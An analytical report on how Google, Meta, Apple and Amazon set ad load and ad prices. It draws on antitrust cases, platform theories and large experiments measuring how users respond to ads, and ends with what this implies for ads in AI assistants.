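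The court thought the government was too quick to dismiss the click-through evidence, since more clicks might well mean better results for advertisers. But it found only weak evidence that the quality-adjusted price had held steady or fallen. The click-through rate could have risen because more people shopped online or searched on phones. Google's records also did not show that it measured an ad's value and set prices accordingly. In the Momiji documents, its staff admitted they had "no way to say what formats should cost", so they followed long-term revenue instead. Google had tried to track something like a quality-adjusted price, called "Excess CPC", but paused that project in late 2019.

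The court also held that Google's higher prices could reflect monopoly power even if its ads had improved. In its example, an ad is worth $10 to the advertiser, and the runner-up's bid sets the price at $5. Google then adjusts the auction until the price is about $9. In a competitive market, a rival could win the business by offering the same ad for $7. Google could charge $9 because, as the court found, it had a monopoly.

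The experiments are the best evidence that Google could raise prices without raising quality. They raised prices at random, so the advertisers who paid more had not received better ads than those who paid less, and most of them kept buying. But most of the decade's growth must have come from other sources, including more searches, more clicks and more businesses competing for customers online. By the time rGSP replaced it, format pricing brought in about 20% of Google's text ad revenue per thousand queries, and removing that would undo little more than one year of growth at 21%. Google estimated that squashing and format charges together would add 15% to revenue, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The pricing knobs were most useful for making up the difference when other sources of growth fell short of the target.

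### What the cap restrained

The cap stopped Google from adding a fifth text ad above the organic results on the pages where advertisers would have paid most for it. Google gave up revenue as a result, although only about 2% of queries had reached four ads. The cap may also have pushed prices up, because when every slot is full, a new advertiser can only get one by outbidding another.

Users would hardly have noticed the higher prices, because a results page looks the same whether A pays $3.00 or $4.80. Most of the immediate cost fell on advertisers. But users were worse off when squashing or a random swap put a less relevant ad first, which counting ads would not have revealed. The Justice Department quoted a 2017 Google document acknowledging "negative user experience consequences".

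The limit on prices came from advertisers and was much less definite than the limit on ads. The court found that the only apparent constraints on Google's pricing were advertiser complaints and bad publicity. Raghavan, who ran search ads at the time, read the pricing strategy paper in January 2019 and asked why it treated pricing as a game between Google and its advertisers, when the price at which an advertiser leaves should depend on what Google's competitors offer.

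## What happened in social feeds, app stores and online shops?

Other companies that sell ads inside a list have made different choices from Google. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years raised its ad load and added new places for ads. Apple showed at most one ad per App Store search for more than nine years, then added more in 2026. On Amazon, about half of the first products a shopper sees are ads.

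### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook sold ads from its early years, mostly in a column beside the page. In 2012 it began putting them in the main News Feed, first on computers and soon afterwards on phones, which have no room for a side column. This eventually cut the number of ads, as Facebook replaced many small ads at the side with fewer, larger ones that users were much more likely to notice. In the last quarter of 2014, Facebook reported showing 65% fewer ads than a year earlier at an average price 335% higher, so its ad revenue still rose by about half.

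By the second quarter of 2016 Facebook was showing 49% more ads than a year before, and the average price had risen 9%, according to Business Insider's *The one note of caution in Facebook's insanely optimistic earnings*. On the call with investors, finance chief David Wehner warned that ad load would grow only modestly for another year and would then be "a less significant factor driving revenue growth". Analysts asked at least five questions about ad load, according to MarTech's *Why “ad load” questions overtook Facebook’s latest earnings call*. AdExchanger said Facebook lacked room for more ads without hurting the user experience. Wehner also said that Facebook had no plans to show fewer ads to raise their price.

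A year later, revenue had not slowed, though Wehner still expected it to, according to Fortune (2017). Meta's annual reports give the yearly change in the number of ads and the average price.

| Year | Ads shown | Average price per ad |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +50% | +5% |
| 2017 | +15% | +29% |
| 2018 | +22% | +13% |
| 2019 | +33% | −5% |
| 2020 | +34% | −10% |
| 2021 | +10% | +24% |
| 2022 | +18% | −16% |
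| 2023 | +28% | −9% |
| 2024 | +11% | +10% |
| 2025 | +12% | +9% |

Wehner was right about 2017, when growth in the number of ads fell from 50% to 15% and higher prices made up most of the difference. But that growth soon picked up again. Multiplying the yearly changes together gives about five times as many ads on Meta in 2025 as in 2016, at an average price only about 40% higher. Over roughly the same period, Google relied much more than Meta on earning more from each ad.

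These figures count impressions, so they also rise when Meta gains users or when people spend longer on its apps. Meta doesn't publish its ad load. Much of the growth came from places that had few or no ads in 2016. Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, showed its first ads in late 2013 and opened to advertisers of all sizes in 2015. It added ads to Stories, posts that disappear after a day, in 2017, and to Reels, its short videos, in 2021. The average price per ad fell in the years when people were spending more of their time on Stories and then Reels, because ads there sold for less. A company can therefore keep adding ads overall after an older feed has reached its limit.

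Reels also show how people can see more ads even when ad load is lower. Meta puts fewer ads among Reels than in its older feeds, and the change cost it revenue in the short term. But when Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users, those who still had them spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who didn't. If people scroll at the same speed, those who spend 48% more time on Instagram see about the same number of ads even if ad load falls by a third.

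### Ad load in *FTC v. Meta*

The evidence about Reels comes from an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, brought against Meta in 2020. The FTC argued that Meta had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends, and it used rising ad load as part of its evidence. Users dislike ads, so adding more to a free app makes it a worse deal for them, as a price increase would. In November 2025 the United States District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. A different judge on the same court had ruled against Google the year before.

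The court accepted that Meta had steadily increased the share of posts that are ads on both apps, and it did not believe Meta's witnesses that ads were harmless. In internal documents, Meta called ads a "tax" on engagement, and Facebook users who see no ads spend 7% more time there. But the court thought users disliked ads only slightly. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users have paid for one.

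The court gave two reasons why a higher ad load did not prove harm. Meta had added many features, so the apps as a whole may have improved. The ads had also improved. Meta had a policy of increasing ad load only when ad quality was rising, and users had become steadily more likely to buy something after seeing an ad. The court also argued on economic grounds that Meta was probably already showing as many ads as users would tolerate, so it could profit from showing more only if each ad had become less of a nuisance.

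The economic argument is incomplete, because the most profitable ad load also rises when advertisers will pay more for each ad, even if users find the ads just as annoying. Suppose an extra ad earns Meta 4 cents but costs it 5 cents in lost use. Meta won't show it. If better targeting raises the advertiser's payment to 6 cents, Meta will. The purchase data are better evidence, though they measure the advertiser's gain more directly than the user's.

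Meta also sets ad load separately for each user. It tracks how often people click on ads and how much ads reduce their use of the app, then shows more ads to users it expects to tolerate them. The FTC called this price discrimination because some users see more ads than others for the same service. The court agreed that this was mostly true but said that ordinary competitive businesses also practice price discrimination. Individual ad loads are harder to measure from outside. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported an average of about 13% for the main Facebook feed, but some people in that average could see far more ads than others.

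### Apple's App Store

Apple launched App Store search ads in October 2016, with a single ad at the top of the results. It kept that limit until March 2026, according to PPC Land, but meanwhile added ads elsewhere in the store. Apple's *News and Updates* gives the dates of most of the changes. In May 2021 an ad appeared on the Search tab, which people see before they type anything. In September 2022 Apple announced ads on the Today tab, the store's front page, and on the pages of individual apps. MacRumors' *Apple Introducing New App Store Ads to Help Users Discover More Apps* (2022) confirms that until then Apple had offered ads only in search results and on the Search tab.

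Apple also made its ads larger and more prominent. In July 2023 it redesigned the Today tab ad so that people could see the whole ad as soon as they opened the tab. That December it enlarged the ad and added moving images to the background. Apple also expanded ad sales from 60 countries and regions in April 2020 to 91 in December 2024, but none of these changes added a second ad to a search.

In December 2025 Apple announced that it would run more ads further down the search results. It said that 65% of downloads start with a search and that the change would help more developers stand out. The ads began in the United Kingdom on 3 March 2026, then in Japan, with the other markets due by the end of that month. PPC Land reported in December that advertisers can't choose between the top and lower positions. Apple also requires an app to be relevant to the search, however much its developer bids,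 according to Search Engine Land's *Apple will add more App Store search ads*.

Published accounts differ on how many ads Apple added. PPC Land describes several new positions, while Žgela (2026), in *Apple Ads placements*, counts one. Even one would double the maximum ad load of a search. Apple's *Ad placement options* lists only four placements because it groups all ads in the search results as one. The list therefore doesn't show this increase in ads per search, Apple's first in almost a decade.

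Apple has not explained why it waited so long. One guess is that it needed ad revenue less than Meta did and had more to lose from a store that people found unpleasant, because it earns most of its money from devices and takes a commission on many app sales. That doesn't explain why the pace picked up in 2026, when Apple also announced ads in its Maps app.

### Amazon's search results

Amazon says it has shown ads in its store since 2006. Its explanation, which recalls the early Google ads, is that its organic ranking favoured products that already had many sales and reviews, so good new products were hard to find. For example, people who searched for USB power cables saw familiar cables, while ads introduced them to portable chargers.

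The FTC and a group of states gave a less flattering history of Amazon's ads in a 2023 antitrust complaint. Fortune (2023) dates the start of the ad business to around 2012 and reports the complaint's allegation that founder Jeff Bezos told the company in 2014 to "go big, very big" on ads. The FTC says that by 2017 ads filled the top of the site and the number on one mobile search had risen fivefold in a year.

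Several outsiders have counted the ads, but each counted a different part of the page.

| Count | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace Pulse, September 2021 | Sponsored products above the first organic result | As many as six, up from two or three |
| Marketplace Pulse, when the ad business was worth $31 billion | First 20 products | Only four organic |
| Consumers' Checkbook, about 2024 | First 25 products in 50 searches | 54% paid |
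| Dash and colleagues, 2024 | All pages of 4,800 searches in four countries | Nearly 30% sponsored |

The oldest count comes from Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the research firm Marketplace Pulse. He told Newsio (2021) that someone searching Amazon for toothpaste on a phone had to swipe two full screens to reach an unpaid result. In Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Burying Organic Search Results*, he described a typical page as a banner of one brand's products, four sponsored products, four organic ones, four more sponsored ones and a video ad. He said Amazon had all of these in place by 2018 or 2019.

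Consumers' Checkbook, a US consumer group, searched Amazon for 50 common products in one day without logging in. The first two to five results were always ads. Adding a brand name to the search reduced the paid share of the first 25 products only from 54% to 44%. Amazon labels one product an "Overall Pick", which it says nobody can buy, but that product appeared eighth on average.

*Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest count. The researchers used software to search Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France and collect every page of results. At least one ad came before the top organic result in 85% of cases. The paper puts the sponsored share at nearly 30%, but its totals of 638,000 sponsored and more than two million organic results give about 24%, so the higher figure may be an average over searches. The share is lower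 than the Checkbook's partly because the count includes later pages, where Amazon has less reason to show as many ads because few shoppers reach them.

The number of ads above the first organic result seems to have reached its present level by about 2021, so these counts don't show a steady rise. Yet Amazon's ad revenue grew from about $31 billion at the time of the Marketplace Pulse article to $68.6 billion in 2025, a figure from Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). Some of that growth came from ads in video and on other websites, and some must have come from people shopping more. Changes in how Amazon chose and priced its ads may explain some of the rest.

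### Are Amazon's ads irrelevant?

The 2023 complaint alleges that Amazon knowingly filled its results with poor ads. Staff called an irrelevant ad a "defect", and Bezos allegedly told executives to accept more defects because the ads earned more than Amazon lost in sales. GeekWire quotes a passage in which executives admit that good organic results could hardly compete with "barely relevant sponsored content". Alleged examples include a search for a Seahawks shirt that returned a Los Angeles Lakers shirt, and a search for water bottles that returned buck urine as the first sponsored product. Senior executives allegedly rejected rules that would have limited such ads, according to Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*.

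Amazon calls the claim about defects "grossly misleading and taken out of context". The company says it mixes organic and sponsored results based on relevance, reviews, price and delivery speed, and cites a survey by the research firm Kantar in which customers rated its ads the most useful and relevant.

The independent evidence is mixed. Consumers' Checkbook found that the ads nearly always matched the search, so the buck urine ad was probably not typical. But an ad can match the search and still be a worse choice than the product it displaces. Dash and colleagues found that almost half of the sponsored products never appeared in the first three pages of organic results. In more than half the cases, the top sponsored products cost 50% more than the top organic ones. On one search for baby wipes, the top four ads averaged $25.80 and the first four organic results averaged $18.83. The comparison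 is imperfect because pack sizes and quality vary, though Dash and colleagues also found that the top ads were usually of lower quality.

Ads can also change the organic results. Amazon ranks products partly by how often people click on and buy them. In its internal experiments, people were 46 times more likely to click on a product when it was advertised, according to FTC figures that Dash and colleagues cite. Buying ads may therefore raise a product's unpaid ranking later and push down products that aren't advertised.

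### A higher price for the same ad

In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought a separate case about Amazon's ad auctions, which Amazon had described as second-price auctions. The complaint alleges that in 2019 Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price", its own estimate of what each ad slot was worth.

Suppose an advertiser bids $3 a click and needs only $1.80 to beat the next ad. If Amazon sets the soft reserve at $2.50, the advertiser pays $2.50. If Amazon sets it at $3.50, the advertiser still wins but pays its full bid of $3. An ordinary reserve price leaves an ad slot empty when no bid meets it, but a soft reserve still lets the slot be filled, so Amazon can use it to raise prices without showing fewer ads.

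The FTC alleges that advertisers paid their full bid for Amazon's Sponsored Products ads 30–40% of the time in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024. In November 2026 it also alleged that Amazon had raised some ad prices by up to 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*.

Amazon replies that such reserves are common and that nobody pays more than they bid. It says that since 2018 the bidding tool has described a bid as the most an advertiser could pay. It also says that the cost per click on these ads was flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while the rate at which clicks or views led to sales rose 24% from 2021 to 2025. The average winning bid fell by half from 2019 to 2024, which Amazon attributes to ranking ads more by relevance and less by price.

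Amazon's figures support part of the FTC's account. If the average bid halved and the price of a click stayed the same, advertisers were paying roughly twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019. Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether that hurt advertisers. Amazon argues that the ads had become more valuable and the old auction would have underpriced them. The FTC says advertisers would have bid less if they had known the rules.

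Neither case has reached a verdict. A judge let most of the 2023 antitrust case go ahead but dropped a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). The trial was due in October 2026 but has been moved to 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*). In October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, and the two sides argued over whether to keep the trial date (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). The March date still stood on 30 November, when Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers.

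### The three cases together

| | Facebook and Instagram | Apple's App Store | Amazon's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ad | Main feed in 2012; Instagram in 2013 | Search results in 2016 | 2006, by Amazon's account |
| Ad load over time | Rose on both apps; about 13% of posts in the main Facebook feed in one study | One ad per search until March 2026, then at least two possible | Two or three ads above the first organic result, then up to six by 2021 |
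| What sped it up | New places for ads; better targeting | New places from 2021; more search ads in 2026 | Allegedly, orders from the top to accept worse ads |
| What slowed it down | Fear of losing use; a lower ad load on Reels | Perhaps other income | Perhaps a page already full at the top |
| Other ways of earning more | Higher prices, especially in 2017 and 2021 | Larger and more prominent ads | Soft reserve prices |

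All three companies show more ads than they did at the start, but their ad loads grew in different ways. People search both Apple's App Store and Amazon's store for things to buy or install, yet for years the two had very different ad loads, so what people search for is not enough to predict how many ads they will see.

### Do platforms decay in stages?

The best-known general explanation is the writer Cory Doctorow's theory of "enshittification", a word he coined in 2022. He set out the theory in an essay the following year and expanded it into a book in 2025. In his account, a platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they find it hard to leave. It then treats them worse to attract business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers depend on it too, it takes the gains for itself, and eventually it dies. He thinks companies behave worse when competition,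 regulation, tools such as ad blockers and the objections of their own staff no longer hold them back, and that greed alone doesn't explain the change because companies were always greedy.

If the FTC's allegations are true, Amazon fits the middle of Doctorow's theory well. By 2017 ads crowded its search results, which hurt shoppers and gave sellers a way to reach them. From 2019 Amazon changed the auction so that sellers paid more for the same clicks. Google fits less well, because it began squashing, which raised advertisers' prices, two years before it moved all its text ads into the main column. Amazon and Facebook were among Doctorow's own examples, so their fit is a weak test of his theory.

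Meta is harder for the theory to explain. Meta's users see more ads, as the theory predicts, but advertisers pay only about 40% more per ad than in 2016, and the ads lead to a sale more often. Meta doesn't seem to be taking back everything it once gave its advertisers. Apple's nine years of restraint don't contradict the theory, which sets no timetable, but without one the theory is little use for predicting when ads will increase. None of these companies is dying, either. Meta's ad revenue rose from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024, and its users have kept using its apps.

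### Attention rents

Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato offer a narrower theory in *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, first published in 2023. In economics, a rent is income earned from controlling something scarce rather than from producing more of it. Here the scarce thing is users' attention, which a platform directs by deciding what they see first. Early in its life, the platform has a strong incentive to show users what suits them best. When its growth slows, it can show paid results first instead. Users then get worse results, and suppliers have to pay for attention they used to earn through the quality of what they offered.

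This theory can be tested, at least roughly, by comparing what a platform shows with what its own organic ranking would have put there. Dash and colleagues did something close to that. In their baby wipes example, the first ad was for a product from one of Amazon's own brands that also came second in the organic results, so the ad moved it up only one place. On the App Store, developers can end up paying for attention they would otherwise have had for free. Žgela discusses "brand defense", where a developer buys ads on searches for its own app so that a rival can't appear above it. The developer may keep its existing customers without gaining new ones, much like the airline in Brin and Page's 1998 example.

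The measurement depends on the organic ranking being the right standard. Amazon can reasonably object that if the ranking favours old products because they are old, an ad for a better new one is worth having, and a high price for it isn't purely rent. The comparison works less well for Facebook, where an ad for shoes replaces a friend's photograph or a stranger's video, because there is no organic ranking of shoes to compare it with. More than four fifths of Meta's growth since 2016, in proportional terms, came from showing more ads rather than charging more for each. Much of it came from new features that people chose to use, so some of it is income from a better product.

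Neither theory easily explains companies that held or cut their ad load. Google kept its limit of four text ads above the results. Facebook showed far fewer ads in 2014 and earned more, and Meta later shifted its users' time to Reels, where it showed fewer ads. These companies didn't give up advertising revenue in the long run, because Google raised the price of a click, Facebook made its ads bigger, and Meta gained much more viewing time in which to show ads. Apple went longest without adding search ads, while it sold ads elsewhere in the store. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato can explain these choices better than Doctorow can, since a company can earn a rent through placement or price without adding ads. But they would need internal figures to show how much of the revenue was rent, and they have called for rules requiring platforms to publish such figures.

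All these companies also survived, so the evidence mostly leaves out platforms that drove their users away with ads, as well as those that showed too few ads to cover their costs. OpenText's web search engine did not last long after the uproar over reports that it sold its top results. MySpace, the largest social network before Facebook, carried plenty of ads as it lost its users, but Facebook was also a better product, so it is hard to tell how much the ads contributed. The ad loads of Meta and Amazon are therefore evidence of what people will put up with from a service they already depend on. A newer service that copied them could lose its users.

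## What stops a platform from showing more ads?

An extra ad earns money on each visit, but it may also lead people to visit less. A company that wants the most revenue should stop adding ads when the revenue lost from fewer visits would equal the revenue gained. Several companies have run large experiments to find that point. Users cut back when they see more ads, but slowly and by less than one might expect. In many cases, the declining revenue from each extra ad seems to limit the number of ads more than the loss of visits does.

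### The most profitable ad load

Take someone who would use a service for an hour a day if it had no ads. Each extra ad per hour reduces that time by a constant proportion, so at *a* ads per hour the person spends e^(−ka) hours. The constant *k* measures sensitivity to ads. If *k* is 0.05, each extra ad cuts use by about 5%. When every ad earns the same price *p*, daily revenue is

*revenue = p × a × e^(−ka)*

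One more ad per hour earns p × e^(−ka) in the time the person still spends. It also loses k × p × a × e^(−ka), the ad revenue from the time they no longer spend. The gain equals the loss when ka = 1, so revenue peaks at a = 1/k. Here is the daily revenue in cents if an ad earns one cent:

| Ads per hour | Revenue if k = 0.05 | Revenue if k = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.89 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 6.07 | **3.68** |
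| 20 | **7.36** | 2.71 |
| 30 | 6.69 | 1.49 |

A company whose test finds a *k* of 0.05 will choose 20 ads. But if the test lasted only a month and people keep cutting back until *k* reaches 0.10, the best choice would have been 10 ads, and showing 20 would earn about 26% less than the maximum. The company would have had no warning, because revenue in the test was 21% higher with 20 ads than with 10.

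The price of an ad doesn't affect the best number of ads, because a higher price raises the gain and the loss equally. Price does matter if an hour of use also brings in *v* cents from another source, such as commissions on sales. The best number is then 1/k − v/p, so with a *k* of 0.10, one-cent ads and four cents of commission, it falls from 10 to 6. The earlier example, in which higher ad prices led Meta to show more ads, relies on some such value. If the hour instead costs four cents to provide, the best number rises to 14, because the company saves money when people leave. Every response from an assistant costs money to compute, so the company running it could have a reason to show more ads than a search engine with equally patient users.

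Extra ads also tend to earn less than the first ones. If each extra ad lowers the average earnings of all the ads by a proportion *m*, revenue peaks at 1/(k + m) ads, or five when both constants are 0.10. Poor ads raise both constants, since they annoy people and attract few clicks.

### How Google measured ad blindness

People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, an effect called ad blindness. They may search as much as ever, so the damage appears in *m* rather than *k*. Good ads can have the opposite effect, which Google's researchers call sightedness.

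Blindness is hard to measure because a change in ads also has an immediate effect on clicks. That effect is often much larger, and it drifts with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. Hohnhold and colleagues got around this by comparing people who were seeing the same kind of ads but had seen different ones in the past. To test a higher ad load, for example, the method works like this:

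1. Google gives a fixed group of users the higher ad load for several months and keeps a second group on the normal one. It identifies them by cookies, small files in their browsers.
2. It then puts both groups back on identical settings. If the first group still clicks less, its members must have learned to.
3. To avoid waiting months for a result, Google also draws a new group every day from a large pool of users who nearly always get the normal ad load. The new group gets the higher load for that day only. On any given day it has the same settings as the fixed group, but only the fixed group is used to them.
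4. Google plots the gap between those two groups over time, which gives a learning curve.

If the daily group clicked on 10% of ads and the fixed group on 9% (invented figures), months of extra ads would have cut people's willingness to click by a tenth. Hohnhold and colleagues plotted this gap for ten changes to ad load and ranking. Each time, it grew quickly at first and then levelled off, with roughly the same learning rate. Their 2015 paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, concludes that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on drove the learning. Google measured quality by the ad's relevance and the standard of the page it linked to.

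The method has two limitations that matter for the history of search ads. The effects of changing the page's appearance were much harder to predict than the effects of changing ad quality, and Google later changed the look of its ads many times. Experiments on a small share of users also can't show how advertisers will respond.

In 2011, Google used the results to make its ad auction account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The researchers estimated that users would respond well enough to raise revenue in the long run. For revenue to hold up with half the ads, the remaining ads must have earned as much in total as the full set. This is less surprising if Google removed the ads that earned least. As Gwern (2017) points out in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, the paper doesn't report how much of the effect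 came from people clicking more and how much from people searching more. But by 2019, Nick Fox was writing about mobile searches with two and a half screens of ads.

### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

The best public estimate of *k* comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays audio ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. These combinations made nine groups, each with 1% of listeners. A control group of another 10% got the normal four breaks an hour, with an average of one and a half ads per break.

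Each extra ad per hour on Pandora reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or giving up Pandora altogether, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they tuned in. The total number of ads mattered much more than how Pandora grouped them, though listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long ones.

The full effect took 12 to 15 months to appear. A 1% increase in ad load had cut listening by about 0.02% after one month and by 0.07% at the end. A one-month test would have underestimated the damage by a factor of three, a larger error than in the example above.

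More ads also led more listeners to subscribe to Pandora's ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners who subscribed by 0.14 percentage points, worth roughly 0.7 cents a month per listener. But it raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, more than twice as much. Listeners over 55 were about twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

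A later Pandora experiment, on more than seven million people, found that subscriptions settle within six months of a change in ad load, but listening takes over a year (*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*). A company that sells an ad-free plan beside a free one, and reviews an increase in ads after six months, will therefore see nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the lost use.

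Not every service shows such a delay. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a version of Google's method on LinkedIn. More ads raised revenue and reduced clicks per ad and activity in the feed, but the later effects were much smaller than the immediate ones. People who seldom visited took longest to adjust. But the experiment had run for only three months, and most of the long-term effects were still growing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how companies run experiments, warns that the effects of a change in ad load can keep shifting after two months, citing Pandora and Google.

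Goli and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the experiment, as an outsider would have to. Standard statistical methods gave a loss of listening 1.7 to 5.5 times what the experiment showed, and wrongly suggested that more ads reduced subscriptions. One reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad. Someone who listens all day runs out of ads and so has a lower ad load, which a simple comparison mistakes for evidence that fewer ads lead to more listening. Claims that ads drove users away from a platform usually rest on weaker evidence than these estimates.

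### Why Pandora didn't play more ads

Pandora's listeners were not very sensitive to ads, even in the long run. With a *k* of about 0.021, the formula puts the most profitable ad load at 48 ads an hour, or one every 75 seconds. Extending the straight line that Goli and colleagues fitted to their data gives 26 an hour, while the control group heard 3.6. Both estimates are too far outside the data to take literally, since no group averaged more than about five ads an hour, but they suggest that lost listening alone can't explain why Pandora played so few ads.

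Part of the explanation is that Pandora couldn't sell all its ad slots. Advertisers filled 76% of the slots in the group with the fewest and 62% in the group with the most, so opening 126% more slots produced only 84% more ads.

An app store experiment shows the same limit in a setting much closer to search. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, worked with a large Android app store in an Asian country. The store had always shown one ad per search, but for 66 days it showed more than five million people between one and six. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by only 43%, so the average slot earned about a quarter of what the single one had. People also installed up to 5% fewer apps, and daily engagement fell by up to 2.2%.

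Results varied widely between searches, which the averages don't show. Extra ads brought in nothing where people seldom installed the advertised app, but were very profitable where they often did. The researchers built a system that sets the number of ads for each search based on recent results. In a 22-day trial on 22 million users, it earned about as much as showing five ads every time, with 3% more installs. It tended to choose either very few ads or many, and averaged 3.1. Careful measurement led Google to halve its ads on phones and this store to triple its own. A company learns from an experiment whether to show more or fewer ads than it does now, and this store had started with one.

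Both results are short-term, and people who saw four or more ads kept using the store less as the test went on. The store also has over 70% of its market, so its users have few alternatives. But lost sales aren't always enough to stop a store from showing ads. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan describe an e-commerce experiment by Sarah Moshary in which removing all ads raised the number of purchases, but the extra commission was less than the lost ad revenue.

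### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads in their newsfeeds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to find out how much ads bother people. In spring 2022, they surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, some with ads and some without. Each user was offered one amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, and some of those who accepted would later be paid if they did so. The researchers then estimated the amount at which half of each group would agree.

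Facebook's monthly value was $31.04 to people who saw ads and $31.95 to people who didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from ads lowering that value by $3.06 to raising it by $1.25, which rules out that ads remove a large part of Facebook's value to users. But Facebook earned an average of only $3.18 a month per user worldwide at the time, so ads could still cost users almost as much as they earn for Facebook.

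People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. This might mean that ads annoy them after all. It could equally mean that an ad takes the place of a more absorbing post, or that people click on ads and leave for another website. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Five of the study's seven authors worked at Meta during the research, though the company is unlikely to have wanted a result showing that ads reduce time spent on Facebook.

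Lost time reduces revenue whatever the reason for it, but the loss is too small to explain why Facebook doesn't show more ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported an average of 13 ads per 100 posts. If that many ads cut use by 9.4%, the simple formula would recommend about 130 ads per 100 posts, which is impossible. Again, something else must hold the number down, such as falling earnings per ad or fear of effects that such experiments miss.

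One such effect is that people influence each other. A person in a small ad-free group still has friends who see ads, so if ads made everyone post less, both groups would have less to read and comparing them wouldn't reveal the loss. Gwern tried to measure this kind of loss by switching a banner ad on and off across a personal website in random two-day blocks over nine months of 2017. Gwern estimated that showing the ad to every visitor would have reduced traffic by 14%. That is a large loss for a single banner, and part of it may have come from readers sharing fewer links, though a result from one blog with an unusual readership may not apply to Facebook.

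Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, adjusts its ads to each user's tolerance, as Meta does. It withholds particular kinds of ads from some people and uses the results to predict how much those ads would reduce each user's activity. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes 18 models that make these predictions, which Snap applies to hundreds of millions of users every week when choosing ads. In terms of the formula, Snap is estimating a separate *k* for each person.

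### Can more ads make people search more?

A count of searches is hard to interpret. Marissa Mayer recalled that people with ads made 3% more Google searches, which would make *k* negative. If that held at every ad load, a search engine could never have too many ads. In the app store experiment, people with more ads also searched up to 3% more, but they installed fewer apps. They were probably searching again because they hadn't found what they wanted.

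*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) provides better evidence that ads can help. It analyses an experiment on 3.3 million users of an unnamed but widely used American search engine. For two months in 2017, the engine moved 17% of the ads in the main column to the side of the page for half of these users, according to *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024). People who kept the normal ads made 2.47% more searches than the others, clicked on 4.2% more ads, and brought in between 4.3% and 14.6% more revenue.

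Several details suggest that these people liked the search engine more, rather than struggling with it. They came back for more separate sessions, not just more searches in one sitting. The increase began at least a day after the extra ad clicks and continued after the experiment ended. It was also larger among people who had earlier used the engine to look for a rival, who should have been the first to leave if ads were driving people away.

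The benefit was greatest when the ads were relevant and the organic results were weak or repetitive. New websites gained most, with the newest tenth receiving 10% more traffic. Sahni and Zhang argue that a search engine is slow to identify a good new site because it relies partly on links from other sites, and that ads let the owner promote it sooner. Amazon defends its own ads with a similar argument.

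The experiment removed the weakest of the ads that had passed a quality test, and found that even those were useful. It didn't test the ads that had failed, so this doesn't mean that a search engine should add ads without limit. The result also doesn't hold everywhere, since an earlier experiment by Sahni on a restaurant search site found no change in use when the site showed slightly fewer ads.

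### What carries over to an assistant?

These experiments disagree mostly because the ads replaced different things. On Pandora, ads interrupted the music people had come to hear, while on a search engine they sometimes took the place of links that were less useful than the ads. An assistant could resemble either, since a shopping request is much like a search, while someone revising a cover letter is closer to the Pandora listener. The app store results suggest that an assistant maker would do best to show several ads on a few kinds of request and none on most.

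Ads may help an assistant's users less than they helped the search users Sahni and Zhang studied. Those ads helped most where the organic results were poor, so an assistant that already gives a good answer leaves less for an ad to add. An ad for a new business that the assistant has no information about would be an exception.

How easily people can switch to a rival also affects *k*, and this may differ considerably between assistants and the services in these experiments. An experiment conducted while no rival shows ads could give a very different estimate of *k* from one conducted after they all do.

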